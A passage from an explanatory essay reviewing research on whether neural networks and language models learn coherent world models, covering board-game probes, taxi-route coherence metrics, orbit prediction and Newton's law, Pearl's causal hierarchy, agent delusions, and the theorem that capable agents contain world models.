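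The two descriptions are partly compatible. A network could use hundreds of local rules to work out the colours and then use the resulting board to choose moves. The edits on impossible positions support the second step, since it also works on boards that never occur. They don't test the first step, because they bypass the rules that produce the board.

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first got every square right. As the board fills up, a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet edits to the network's internal board still worked in this half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways of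 finding legal moves, or that it starts with a rough answer and uses the board to correct it.

I think the objection is right about how the network computes the board but doesn't show that the board is absent. In practice, it matters for unfamiliar games. A program that applies the rules of Othello gets every board right, whereas a collection of rules that works on typical games may fail on an unusual one. Something similar may happen on maps. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict routes and compared the networks' internal activity on pairs of routes with the same destination and next position. On a scale where 1 means that the activity points in the same direction, the similarity was 0.22 to 0.29 in networks that learned to predict only the next token. It was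 somewhat better, at 0.28 to 0.46, in networks that also learned to predict later tokens. Measuring how often such differences lead to mistakes requires testing the network's outputs, because probes and edits can't show this.

### Places, dates and programs

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world inside models trained on ordinary text rather than board game moves. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity at the end of the name. On places the probes had not seen, the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). It did much worse on locations within New York City, with an R² of 0.36, probably because most of them are obscure. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (R² of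 0.84) and when songs, films and books came out (0.89).

But the probe may have learned the geography during its own training, rather than finding it in the model. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. The probe could learn the latitude and longitude of France and assign those coordinates to every French place. Its output would look like a map even though the model contained no coordinates.

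Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when they trained the probe. On a measure where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, the error for places in a country rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left that country out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error was 0.43, only a little better than random. They seem right to call the country result weak evidence that the model itself has learned the geography, and to accept that it may use a more complicated hierarchy of regions instead. They also found individual neurons whose activity follows location or date, which makes it less likely that the probes created the pattern.

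In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard also tested whether probes were computing the states themselves, but used a different method. They trained a transformer on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data gave examples of the grid before and after each program ran, but not the states in between. Probes could still recover these intermediate states. As a control, the researchers changed the meanings of the instructions and trained new probes to read the states that the programs would then produce. If the probes were running the programs themselves, they should have done about as well with either set of meanings. They did worse with the changed meanings, which suggests that the original meanings came from the network.

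A map of places is also static, and tracking something that changes over the course of a text is harder. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the map as an ingredient of a world model. They conjecture, but have not shown, that the language model uses it for causal prediction.

### Objects that move between boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three openly available models. The main results are for CodeLlama-13B, and the team also ran some tests on the smaller Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. All three are much less capable than the best current systems, but researchers can inspect their internal activity. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence.

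Tang and colleagues looked in the models' activity at the final "the" for a running list of what is in every box, like one a person might keep. For objects that the text had mentioned, linear probes for each object's location had an accuracy below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box that the question asked about reached nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The models also didn't seem to work through the changes in order from one layer to the next. They apparently gather the relevant information all at once, and only after the question names a box.

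After the Othello episode, we should be careful about concluding from failed linear probes that a model has no list, since it might store the list in a form these probes can't read. The case for Tang and colleagues' account is stronger because they also worked out how the models handle removal, and then correctly predicted new mistakes.

For the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read the removal from the model's activity at both "jar" and "2". When the researchers erased this information at "jar", CodeLlama's answer listed the jar in Box 2 again. Erasing it at "2" had no such effect, although edits at the box number did work for objects that the text had added to a box, so the method can work there. The probes could therefore read information at "2" that the model didn't use. From the probes alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model links each removal to a particular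 box.

The mark at "jar" makes the model avoid the word "jar" but doesn't specify the box, which is enough when there is only one jar. To test texts with two of the same object, Tang and colleagues put a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removed the one from Box 0, and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left out the second pill 56% of the time, and Llama did so 27% of the time. When a text took an object out of one box and later put it in another, CodeLlama left it out of its answer 62% of the time but Llama only 1%, so this failure isn't common to all language models.

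Millière and Buckner suggest a demanding test of whether a model represents something. When the model makes a mistake, its internal activity should contain the corresponding error, and correcting that activity should correct the output. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test. When they erased the removal mark in the two-pill cases that CodeLlama had got wrong, the missing pill returned to the answer 73% of the time. The same edit worked only 24% of the time when an object had moved to another box, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two changes right.

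The models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps helps because the model then has to track changes over shorter stretches of text. A model that writes down the contents of each box after every change can also read the list from its own text instead of holding the whole list in its internal activity.

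## Testing whether a model's knowledge of a world is coherent

Researchers can also test a network's knowledge of a system from its outputs alone, but the obvious test, checking how often its predicted next step is valid, is misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show why with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one in seven, whatever the earlier moves, has no information about the board. On a grid 1,000 rows high, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because hardly any positions have a full column.

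Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's possible next moves are exactly right after every history, it has recovered the whole system. Being nearly right guarantees much less, because two positions may allow the same moves for the next ten turns and differ only later. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about machines with a finite number of states, if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

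### Two measures of coherence

A street has four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi starts at A and drives one junction east or west at a time. The state is the junction where the taxi is. The history "east" takes it to B, and so does "east, east, west", while "east, east" takes it to C.

We can test a network trained on such lists by checking which continuations it accepts, since it contains no map we can look at directly. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

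The first measure, sequence compression, uses pairs of histories that reach the same state. For each pair, the network scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both histories, and 0 if it accepts any continuation after the first that it rejects after the second. Compression precision is the average score over many pairs. For example, "east" and "east, east, west" both leave the taxi at B, so a network that accepts "west" after the first but rejects it after the second scores 0 for that pair.

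The second measure, sequence distinction, uses histories that reach different states, such as "east" (B) and "east, east" (C). The taxi can go either way from both junctions, so the next move can't separate them. But it can go east twice from B and only once from C. For any such pair, let T be the shortest continuations that the true map allows after the first history but not after the second. Let M be the shortest ones that the network accepts after the first but not after the second. Then:

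distinction recall = share of T that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

distinction precision = share of M that the true map allows after the first history and forbids after the second

If we look at most two moves ahead, T contains only "east, east". A network that accepts "east, east" after both histories has a recall of 0. Another network might correctly reject "east, east" at C but also wrongly reject "west" there. Its M then contains both sequences, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2.

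A network could easily do well on either measure alone. One that accepts every continuation after every history scores perfectly on compression, and one that treats every history as a new place may score very well on distinction.

### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They generated three sets of routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, writing each route as the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. The first set contained only shortest paths. For the second, they randomly altered the lengths of the streets before finding the shortest path, to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks. They trained transformers on each set and tested them on pairs of places that were not in the training data.

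Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current junction from the networks' internal activity at least 91% of the time.

The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

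| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

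They also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors in the routes could not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

The distinction scores are partly unfair to the network trained on shortest paths. A legal but roundabout turn never occurs in its data, so even the best possible predictor of that data would give it almost no probability. The measure then treats the street as missing from the network's map. This doesn't explain the network's poor compression score, since the shortest way from a junction to a destination is the same however the taxi got there.

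Compression precision is also very strict. If a continuation has a token with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other, the pair scores 0, though Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and rules. The random-walk network failed on half its pairs and still coped when half of its turns were detours, so a network can score poorly on compression and still navigate well. Variety in the training routes seems to have mattered more for handling detours. The same happened in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after detours, while one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately after detours.

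Training a network to predict later turns as well as the next one might improve its map, but Zhong and colleagues found that it can also strengthen links that appear in none of the training routes. They used a tiny linear model and two routes that end at the same place, which we can call home–church–station and school–park–station. Training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from home to the park, because church and park both lead to the station and the training signal did not fully distinguish them. They addressed this by tying the predictions for later steps to the network's own internal activity at those steps.

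### Orbits without gravity

In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his finding that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation came decades later and applied to much more than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's law.

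Their test, the inductive-bias probe, measures how a network generalises from a few examples of something new. It is a different kind of test from the probes that read internal activity. On our street, we could paint each junction red or blue at random, fine-tune the network on a few histories labelled with their colours, and have it predict the colours for other histories. We would then repeat this many times with new random colours. A network that organises histories by junction should always give "east" and "east, east, west" the same colour, because they end at the same junction. It should often give different colours to histories that end at different junctions.

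Vafa and colleagues tried almost exactly this on a line of five positions. Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating move sequences that lead to the same position alike, and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that lead to different positions. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

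For the orbits, they simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of the planets, written as tokens. Its forecasts for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Over a single step, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. It gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

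They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law says:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, the predictions were poor. The team then fine-tuned the network on thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five.

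Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and it returns a nonsensical one when the predictions are bad, so these formulas are hardly alternative theories of gravity that the network had learned. The test also has a problem. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the simple method was given. The network could not learn this mass from the positions, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star.

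But this can't be the whole explanation. In the solar system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and gave it two known answers from each orbit before testing it on the rest. This network led to the force law F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

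Some of their other results are more favourable to the networks. They tested whether pretrained networks could reconstruct Othello boards and found that even a wrong board often allowed exactly the right set of moves. The networks seem to have kept as much of the board as they needed to predict moves. Learning to predict moves also helped with other tasks. A transformer with this training could then learn to identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without it. Yet the first transformer did no better than the second on the inductive-bias probe for Othello, so the probe apparently misses some of what training on moves teaches.

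### Getting from Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and a network starts training with no indication that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001. In the released network, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the tokens' internal representations with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such imprecise positions make it harder to learn a law that depends on distance.

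Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers plain numbers. This made small errors build up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. To teach the transformers to recover from errors, they added random noise to the positions during training. With the right amount of noise, the transformers predicted orbits better than ones that used tokens.

They still behaved more like Kepler than Newton. With 100 past positions to look at, a network's activity contained the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less precisely (R² ≈ 0.9). When the researchers limited it to two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian forecast because, over a short time step,

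next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that sees only two points can't fit an ellipse by looking back along the orbit, so it has to work out something equivalent to the acceleration.

The same formula makes the result less impressive. If we know the last two positions and have a good forecast of the next one, we can get the acceleration by adding and subtracting. A linear probe can do that, so it is almost certain to find the force if the network's forecast is accurate. All the orbits had the same sun and the same time step. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed. They have shown that the format of the data and the length of the history affect what a probe can find, but it isn't clear that their network could use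 Newton's law for anything besides forecasting these orbits.

The networks that saw the longer history also made better forecasts. Fitting an ellipse is the better way to continue ellipses from slightly noisy positions, so training that rewards accurate forecasts does not favor applying Newton's laws. Newton's laws work better when something new happens, such as a rocket firing or a second star passing by.

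Another approach is to supply some of the physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) improved the forecasts of token-based orbit models by also training them to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. They also built a network that takes two images of a pendulum and calculates its motion with learned equations of mechanics. Over 400 steps, its average error in the angle of a simple pendulum was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a network that predicted visual features. For a damped pendulum, the errors were 0.04 and 1.13. But the researchers had chosen the form of the equations and trained the network on true positions, velocities and accelerations.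 They also warn that a network may get better at estimating a physical quantity without making more reliable long forecasts.

### Chess opponents that look for mistakes

A test on typical histories may miss the ones where a network fails, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for failures deliberately. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six datasets and four training methods. The networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary games. An attacking program then played White against each network from 1,000 openings, always making legal moves. Its most effective strategy was to choose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

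Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this attack succeeded 97% of the time. Choosing White's moves at random succeeded 67% of the time. In about half of the attack's successes, the network made an illegal move. In the rest, it predicted the end of the game too early, which the researchers also counted as a success.

The network that seemed strongest had learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. The attack beat it in just under 40% of games, but in 86% when Balogh and Jelasity started from 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening. Sensible play rarely leads to such positions, so the training data contained few of them. Most of the network's apparent knowledge of the rules depended on staying close to normal play, as with the taxi networks that had seen only shortest paths.

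Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million raised the average length of a game under the strongest attack from 21 to 52 moves. Training a network to spread its probability over all the legal moves, instead of predicting the move played, raised this to 81. This teaches the rules more directly, since a network trained only on good moves can't easily tell a bad move from an illegal one. But many of these networks failed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, whereas a chess player who knows the rules can apply them in a game of any length.

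Training the networks to output the board as well as predict moves made almost no difference. Balogh and Jelasity also found that misleading the board probe was a poor way to cause illegal moves, and they conclude that most of their networks' predictions do not depend on the board that the probe reads. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's finding that removing a piece from a chess network's internal board changed its moves accordingly. But Balogh and Jelasity used only the last layer, just before the network outputs a move, and a network could use the board in its middle layers but not in its last. Their result is a good reason to distrust last-layer probes, but weaker evidence about the whole network.

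### Large language models and people

All these networks are small by current standards, and each learned about one system from bare records of what happened in it. A large language model has also read explanations. Thousands of textbooks state the law of gravity, so the model doesn't have to discover it from a list of coordinates. It can also write out its reasoning, which the small networks could not. The small networks' failures show that accurate prediction doesn't reliably produce a coherent model of a system, but they don't show that a large language model lacks one.

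The evidence on language models themselves is limited. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually allowed different further clues after each set. The highest compression precision was 0.53, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

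In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor, although the problem is easy for someone who thinks of Newton's law. The masses in one system don't change, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, and one known force is enough to calculate the rest. All three models had surely read about the law, so here they lacked the ability to recognise when it applied. The test was small, with five solar systems, and newer models may well do better than these ones from 2025.

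The finding about training data probably carries over best to language models. Networks trained on random routes or random Othello games coped with surprises, while networks trained on sensible behaviour often did not. Most text describes sensible behaviour. Chemists write up reactions they had some reason to try, and doctors record treatments they thought might work. A language model may therefore be least reliable about the unusual actions for which a prediction would be most valuable, though textbooks and reports of failures should reduce the problem.

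Perfect coherence is too high a standard for having a world model, since people would not pass these tests perfectly either. San Diego is east of Reno, but many Americans believe it is west because California is west of Nevada. Someone can know both cities well and still have an inconsistent mental map. Kepler would have failed the force test, even though he knew how planets move.

The comparison with a taxi driver is also unfair to the networks in one respect. A driver who takes a detour can see the next junction, whereas a network has to work out where it is from its own list of turns. A person who couldn't see the streets might do no better. Still, the shortest-path network's success rate fell from 99% to 69% when only one turn in a hundred was a detour, which matters to anyone who wants to use it for navigation.

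## Learning what actions do from records of actions

The kitchen watcher could not tell what would happen if nobody touched the kettle, because the forecast averaged over what the cook tended to do. If the records include the action taken each time, a network can learn a separate prediction for each action. Those predictions may still not isolate the action's effect, because people's reasons for choosing an action may also affect what happens next.

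Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease:

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Not treated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

If the notes record only the treatment and the outcome, a network trained on them will learn the recovery rates in the bottom row. Its forecasts for this hospital will be accurate, but anyone who takes them as advice will stop using the treatment. That would be a mistake, because the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones. It looks harmful in the bottom row only because the doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients.

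To find out what would happen if the doctors treated everyone, we have to weight the two recovery rates by how common severe and mild cases are among all patients:

treat everyone: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

treat no one: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with a "do" operator. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that the operator models an experiment such as a randomized trial. P(recover | treat) is the recovery rate among patients the doctors happened to treat. P(recover | do(treat)) is what the rate would be if someone gave every patient the treatment.

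P(recover | treat) = sum over severity of P(severity | treat) × P(recover | treat, severity)

P(recover | do(treat)) = sum over severity of P(severity) × P(recover | treat, severity)

Only the weights differ. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients but 50% of all patients.

To justify the second formula, we need to know how severe each case was, and also that severity influenced the doctors' choices, that the treatment did not influence severity, and that nothing else affected both the choices and the outcomes. A second hospital could have exactly the same table even if its doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat and recorded severity a week later. There, treatment would raise the share of severe cases from 20% to 80%. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 50% and treating no one would give 68%, as in the bottom row. We can't tell the two hospitals apart from their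 tables, but a sentence describing how the doctors chose whom to treat would be enough.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026). An association question asks what to expect after seeing something, such as how often treated patients recover. An intervention question asks what would happen if somebody acted, for instance by treating everyone. A counterfactual question asks how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a treated patient would have recovered without the treatment.

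Complete answers at a higher level also answer the questions below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats observation as the special case of an intervention that sets nothing. But according to *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026), Pearl proved that observations alone, however many there are, cannot in general answer questions about interventions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits Elias Bareinboim and colleagues with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which establishes that data from a lower level do not in general determine the answers at a higher one. For example, the two hospitals have identical records but call for opposite advice.

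Answers at the second level don't always settle questions at the third level either. Suppose a randomized trial confirms that 40% of severe patients recover with the treatment and 20% without it. A severe patient takes the treatment and does not recover. The trial can't determine whether this patient would have recovered without it, because its results fit two different possibilities. In the first, the treatment never hurts anyone, and 20% of patients recover either way, 20% only with the treatment, and 60% in neither case. This patient would then not have recovered without it. In the second, 40% recover only with the treatment, 20% only without it, and 40% in neither case. A third of the treated patients who fail to recover would then have recovered without it.

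### Why text is more than observation

A language model only observes text, but it isn't confined to the first level of the hierarchy, because the text also describes interventions. A journal article may report that researchers assigned patients by coin toss and that 65% of the treated group recovered. A textbook may mention that doctors save a drug for the worst cases, which is the fact needed to correct the hospital's records. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading about a trial doesn't turn its results into mere observations. The hierarchy still limits where a correct answer can come from. Somebody must have intervened or supplied a causal assumption, and the model must have access to the result or the assumption.

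Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal facts but think language models merely recite them. A structural causal model specifies how each variable in a system depends on the others. The paper defines a "meta" version whose variables are facts about other causal models, such as the fact that a drug causes drowsiness. A language model can learn correlations between such facts from text without learning how any drug works. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models rely on these correlations whenever they answer a causal question correctly, and they found that the models of the time were poor even at reciting causal facts. An earlier version of the paper, which Lampinen and colleagues quote, concluded that nobody should expect causal ability of this kind to generalize.

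When researchers have already answered a question, a model may only need to recite the answer. A doctor who looks up the result of a trial makes a better decision than one who reasons from scratch. But for a new drug or reaction, there is no known answer to recite, so the model has to work it out from related facts or find it by experiment.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn to experiment without doing any experiments during training. They built an artificial world with five variables, A to E. Every episode had new causal links between the variables, with random strengths and some noise. An agent first had five steps to experiment, setting one variable to a high or low value at each step and seeing what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose which variable to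 set.

The training data came from an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the links between them and then took the best action. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. D never affected E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but E depended mainly on D in the test episodes. An agent that had only memorized which variables affect E would therefore fail.

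The agent came close to the best possible reward. Simple rules can also earn some reward here, so the researchers compared its choices with those of four such rules, including repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of E and setting the variable most strongly correlated with E. The agent's choices matched the expert's considerably better than those of any of the rules. In a version with ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered, it also learned to experiment on just those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

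The agent still had to intervene to discover the links in each new world, so its success doesn't contradict Pearl. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments, or only let the agent watch the variables change by themselves, it did much worse. Imitation had taught it a method for finding out what actions do. Variety in the training data mattered too, as it did for the taxi networks. The original training worlds had 1,277 possible patterns of links. With 428 patterns the agent did less well on new ones, and with 195 it did poorly.

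Explanations could also replace some of the missing experiments. In another task, the object that earned a reward differed from the others in colour, shape and texture all at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, while those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations in text can supply the link to the outside world that Pearl says is missing from purely statistical learning. This works only if the explanations are right, because the agents followed whichever explanation they had trained on.

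The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In their game, a hidden feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla could change one feature of an object and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such trials, it had to choose among three new objects, each unique in a different feature. The prompt contained four example games in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two, while in the test game it was the third.

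Chinchilla could generalize to the third feature only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the secret feature, no example showed a test of texture, and Chinchilla did far worse when texture was the answer.

This is a small result. The researchers picked the best of ten prompts for each condition, and the examples were nearly a template in which the model had to change one word. But Chinchilla could not have learned from any document which feature this particular game would reward. It had to use the results of its own experiments, so the claim that causal ability never generalizes is too strong. The result does not show that a language model's answer about a real drug comes from anything more than recall. A method learned in a game with three possible answers also may not work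 in a laboratory, where experiments are slow and their results are noisy.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model that has learned from other people's actions can also go wrong when it starts to act. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues describe "delusions", in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the situation.

Suppose a language model has trained on notes from the first hospital, which never mention severity, although the doctors could see it. The model now manages a new patient by predicting the next words of the patient's notes. Half of the patients in its training data were treated, so it writes "treated" with a probability of 0.5. If it writes "treated", it then uses that word to predict what comes next. In the training data, 80% of treated patients were severe cases, so the model continues as if this patient is probably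 severe, and predicts a 50% chance of recovery. But the model chose the treatment without any information about the patient, so the case is still as likely to be mild as severe, and the true chance of recovery is 65%.

Seeing the outcome doesn't remove the error. If the patient recovers, the probability that the case was severe is:

correct: 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.31

with the delusion: 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64

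The model might therefore go on to recommend follow-up care that only a severe case needs.

To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues say, an agent must treat each action it has chosen as an intervention, and learn about the situation only from what happens afterwards. Doing this exactly requires a causal model. They also propose a method for training a network to treat its actions this way, but Lampinen and colleagues note that the method needs an expert who is available during training, so a fixed set of records is not enough. The delusion does not arise if there are no hidden factors. If the notes had recorded everything the doctors based their decisions on, the word "treated" would have added no information about the patient.

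Ordinary text often leaves such factors out. For example, people who write down an exact date have usually checked it. A model that guesses a date may continue as a well-informed writer would, because the exact dates in its training data mostly came from such writers. Reinforcement learning may help. Lampinen and colleagues expect models trained actively in this way to develop more reliable causal strategies than models that only imitate.

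### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is sufficiently capable of reaching many different goals, its behaviour determines an approximate transition model of its environment. The proof holds however the agent learned, so it doesn't support Sutton's view that a system has to learn consequences by acting.

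The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

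We can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof explains how to get this estimate. On the old gas stove, turning the knob lights the burner with a probability of 0.9. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. Lift the kettle first, then turn the knob on ten separate occasions and have the burner light at most k times.
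2. Do nothing first, then turn the knob on ten separate occasions and have the burner light more than k times.

The agent can't control how often the burner lights, so it should pick the likelier option, and its first action shows which one it picked. At k = 8, the first option has a 26% chance of success and the second has 74%, so a perfect agent picks the second and does nothing. At k = 9, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it picks the first and lifts the kettle. Because it switches at nine out of ten, we estimate that the burner lights with a probability of about 0.9, without looking inside the agent or watching it light the stove. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, we can recover the whole transition model.

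An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the bound depends on δ. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21. With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 at that depth and at most about 0.03 at a depth of 201. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have information about P accurate to within 0.1 at a depth of 201.

Rare events are an important exception. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the error bound at a depth of 201 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the event's probability. A capable agent could therefore treat the event as impossible, which would be dangerous if the event were an explosion.

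The agent's goals must also extend beyond the next step. Someone who only wants to light the burner immediately should turn the knob whether it works 90% or 10% of the time, as long as nothing else works better. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot infer any limits on the transition probabilities from the behaviour of an agent with only immediate goals.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents trained on more experience and the goals became deeper, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 to 0.03. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But the agents already planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, not that agents without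 an explicit model acquire one in practice.

The proof also tests the agent's knowledge of P with goals that few people have, such as having a burner light at most eight times out of ten. An agent could be very good at making tea without being able to choose between such goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens this objection by using simpler goals. For example, we can offer the agent a choice between having the burner light r times in a row and having it fail once. If P = 0.9, a perfect agent prefers the run of successes up to r = 21 and the single failure from r = 22, which places P between about 0.897 and 0.901. The agent still has to be good at goals of this sort, and ordinary competence doesn't guarantee that.

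A transition model also leaves out some causal knowledge. When water boils, a kettle steams and whistles at once. An agent can predict both without knowing that the steam causes the whistle, but it needs to know this if the whistle is removed. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the forerunner of the newer theorem, that an agent that can cope with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Reaching new goals in a familiar environment requires less causal knowledge.

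### Language-model agents

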